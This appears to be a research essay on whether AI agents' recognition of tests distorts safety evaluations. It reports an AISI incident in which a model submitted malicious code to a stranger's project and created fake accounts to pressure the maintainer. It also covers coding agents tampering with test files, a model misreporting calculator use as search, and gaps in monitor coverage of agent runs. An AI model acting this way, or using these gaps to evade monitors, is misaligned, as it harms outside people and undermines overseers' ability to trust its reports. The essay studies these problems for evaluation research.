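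### Changing what the agent believes

To learn whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, experimenters have to change whether the model recognises it. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, as Marius Hobbhahn describes in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The researchers found internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed certain of these features, the model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognition had been reducing misbehaviour. But this interpretation assumes that suppressing the features affected misbehaviour only by reducing recognition. A feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice that a request is harmful, and suppressing it would then increase misbehaviour even in a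 model that did not recognise the test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite effect. All six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was for. Telling models that they were in a test did not significantly change their performance. Naming the test's true objective changed it substantially, and naming a false one changed it substantially in the opposite direction.

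The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because telling a model that it is in a test adds nothing if the model already knows. The second suggests that a yes-or-no variable for whether an agent recognizes a test is too coarse. A coding agent may leave the test file alone if it thinks the test measures honesty, but may edit the file more readily than it would for a real user if it thinks the test measures how many problems it can pass.

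So recognition can cause misbehaviour as well as prevent it. Without the assumption that recognition never causes an edit, the lower limit on the rate becomes *m* − *r*, or zero if *r* is larger than *m*. An agent that tampers in 60% of tests and recognises 45% of the tests might tamper in as few as 15% of the same runs if it recognised none.

### The AISI replays

In July 2026 an agent seriously breached a test's boundaries because it treated real people as part of the test. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, unlike in the incidents caused by a misconfigured environment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted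 malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. This was not reward tampering, but it raises the similar question of whether the agent attacked because it lacked information or would have attacked anyway.

AISI (2026) tried to answer this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, the model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet connection was real. Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue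 for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses to its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. "Continuing" included preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. Only an added section telling it not to attack made a large difference, and even then it attacked in three of 25 runs.

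The researchers set the contents of the summary and let the model produce the rest, so they can estimate how those contents affected what followed. The model attacked in all 25 runs that included all 16 statements, which implies, with 95% confidence, an attack rate above about 89%. The explicit prohibition lowered the rate to 12%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 31%. These results are strong evidence that missing information about the maintainer does not explain the attack by itself, because supplying the information did not stop it.

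The replays used fresh randomness, invented responses and a reworded starting point, so they measure interventional quantities and do not establish what the original run would have done with a different summary. They also changed the model's evidence without directly setting its beliefs. The answers about harm came from separate continuations in which someone asked the model about it, and the question may have prompted a thought the model never had while working. Among the models that attacked, the share of attacking runs containing any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm someone, but when the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between answer and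 action.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and all of its invalid reasons supported that conclusion. In 90% of its answers on this question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files. Confirming the suspicion about training would require data from training, which AISI acknowledges it did not have.

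The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

Attacks by Anthropic's models could have fallen because newer training improved their alignment or because it made them better at recognizing tests. Attack rates alone cannot separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, though it identified one 45% of the time when asked. The newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation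 is right. An experiment could help by suppressing recognition in a newer model and checking whether attacks return.

GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret because the model stated, correctly, in 89% of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated. It may behave differently when it believes they are real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence when a model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes also say this in real use. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

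### Runs that nobody recorded

Recorded runs can mislead overseers even if the agent never suspects a test. They will be a biased sample if the factors that make tampering likely, such as the kind of task or the stage of training, also affect which runs are recorded.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a project of METR and Redwood Research, estimates how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company's monitors covered as of 21 July 2026. Rein and Kaufman found that the monitors did not cover reinforcement learning runs when their exercise began. For internal use, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that they estimated coverage at 99.2% of activity in the coding tool Codex and roughly 75% to 94% of another class of agent traffic.

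Suppose monitors flag 1% of the runs they cover and make no mistakes. The overall rate then depends on the missing runs:

| Share of runs covered | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75% to 25.75% |
| 94% | 0.94% to 6.94% |
| 99.2% | 0.99% to 1.79% |

Overseers could narrow these ranges by assuming that the missing runs resemble the others, but they would have little reason to assume this about training runs. Reward shapes the agent's habits during training, so that is when the agent would learn to tamper, and logs of ordinary use can't replace the missing training logs.

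OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). METR's exercise did not assess that expansion, which also doesn't cover earlier runs, including those that helped train models already in use.

Recorded runs can also be cut short. In AISI's scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted delivery in 8% of runs, but 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before they were due to finish. If every interrupted run had gone on to attempt delivery, the rate could have been as high as about 85%. That is surely too high, but AISI thinks longer runs might have produced more attacks.

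### The case for trusting tests

People who rely on tests can accept all of this and reply that overseers should build better tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) put coding assistants in realistic situations where they could sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. Ivanov reports making a set of alignment tests, called LURE, that are indistinguishable from production data. Some evidence also suggests that such tests predict real behaviour. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI built tests from the recorded failures and found that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in production.

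Test scenarios have to look real to the agent, and a more capable agent may notice cues that earlier detectors missed. The scenarios also have to include the conditions that make misbehaviour possible. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios, but the main reason that appeared in its reasoning was practical obstacles, so it might attempt delivery where accounts are easier to create.

Overseers can sample test situations from real use instead of inventing them. In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. They compared these forecasts with what GPT-5.4 did after release, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts usually got the direction right, and they did better than forecasts from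 prompts chosen for being difficult. Overall, though, they were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

The study also measured how far each of the two assumptions failed. The researchers checked the first by having GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own deployment and comparing the results with its real replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so apart from chance any difference came from the test environment. They checked the second by comparing its replies to those conversations with its replies to older ones. The test environment caused the largest errors, the worst of which concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the test environment had matched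 deployment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The model took replayed traffic for a test about as rarely as it did real use, so recognition does not explain why that environment failed. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed. A test can evidently change something its designers did not mean to change, without the agent noticing.

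Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their commands depend on files and services that may have changed. In a further experiment with about 120,000 internal coding runs, a language model imitated the responses to an agent's commands. When it had access to the saved code, past responses and read-only services, another model mistook the resulting runs for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

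Sampling traffic requires records of past use that resembles future use, and usually only the developer has these records. The ChatGPT sample excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, among others. New tools also create situations that don't appear in any old conversation. A sample may also miss rare failures. If one conversation in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

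*Transportability* theory offers a way to use tests that do not resemble real use, provided overseers know how the two differ. If only the mix of tasks differs, they can reweight the results:

P(edit in use) = Σ P(edit | task *t*, in tests) × P(task *t* in use)

Suppose the coding agent edits the test file on 2% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. If 90% of the tested tasks are short, the measured rate is 3.8%. If only 40% of the tasks in use are short, the rate in use will be 12.8%. Overseers can calculate this before anyone uses the agent.

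When data are missing for part of the target setting, the theory can still provide bounds. Park and Lee derive bounds on the reward of an action in a new environment from data gathered in others. Suppose 40% of the coding agent's tasks in use are short, 35% are long, and 25% involve a tool that no test included. The tested kinds contribute 7.8 percentage points and the new kind could contribute anywhere from 0 to 25, so the overall rate is between 7.8% and 32.8%.

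These calculations require a diagram that marks every mechanism that differs between tests and use, and a record of the task features that matter. They also require the agent to respond to a given task in the same way in both settings. Test data alone cannot confirm this, and an agent that recognises tests may respond differently in use. Overseers could try adding the agent's belief about whether it is being tested to the diagram and reweighting by that too. They would then need test runs in which the agent believes it is in real use, but an agent that recognises every test would never produce such a run.
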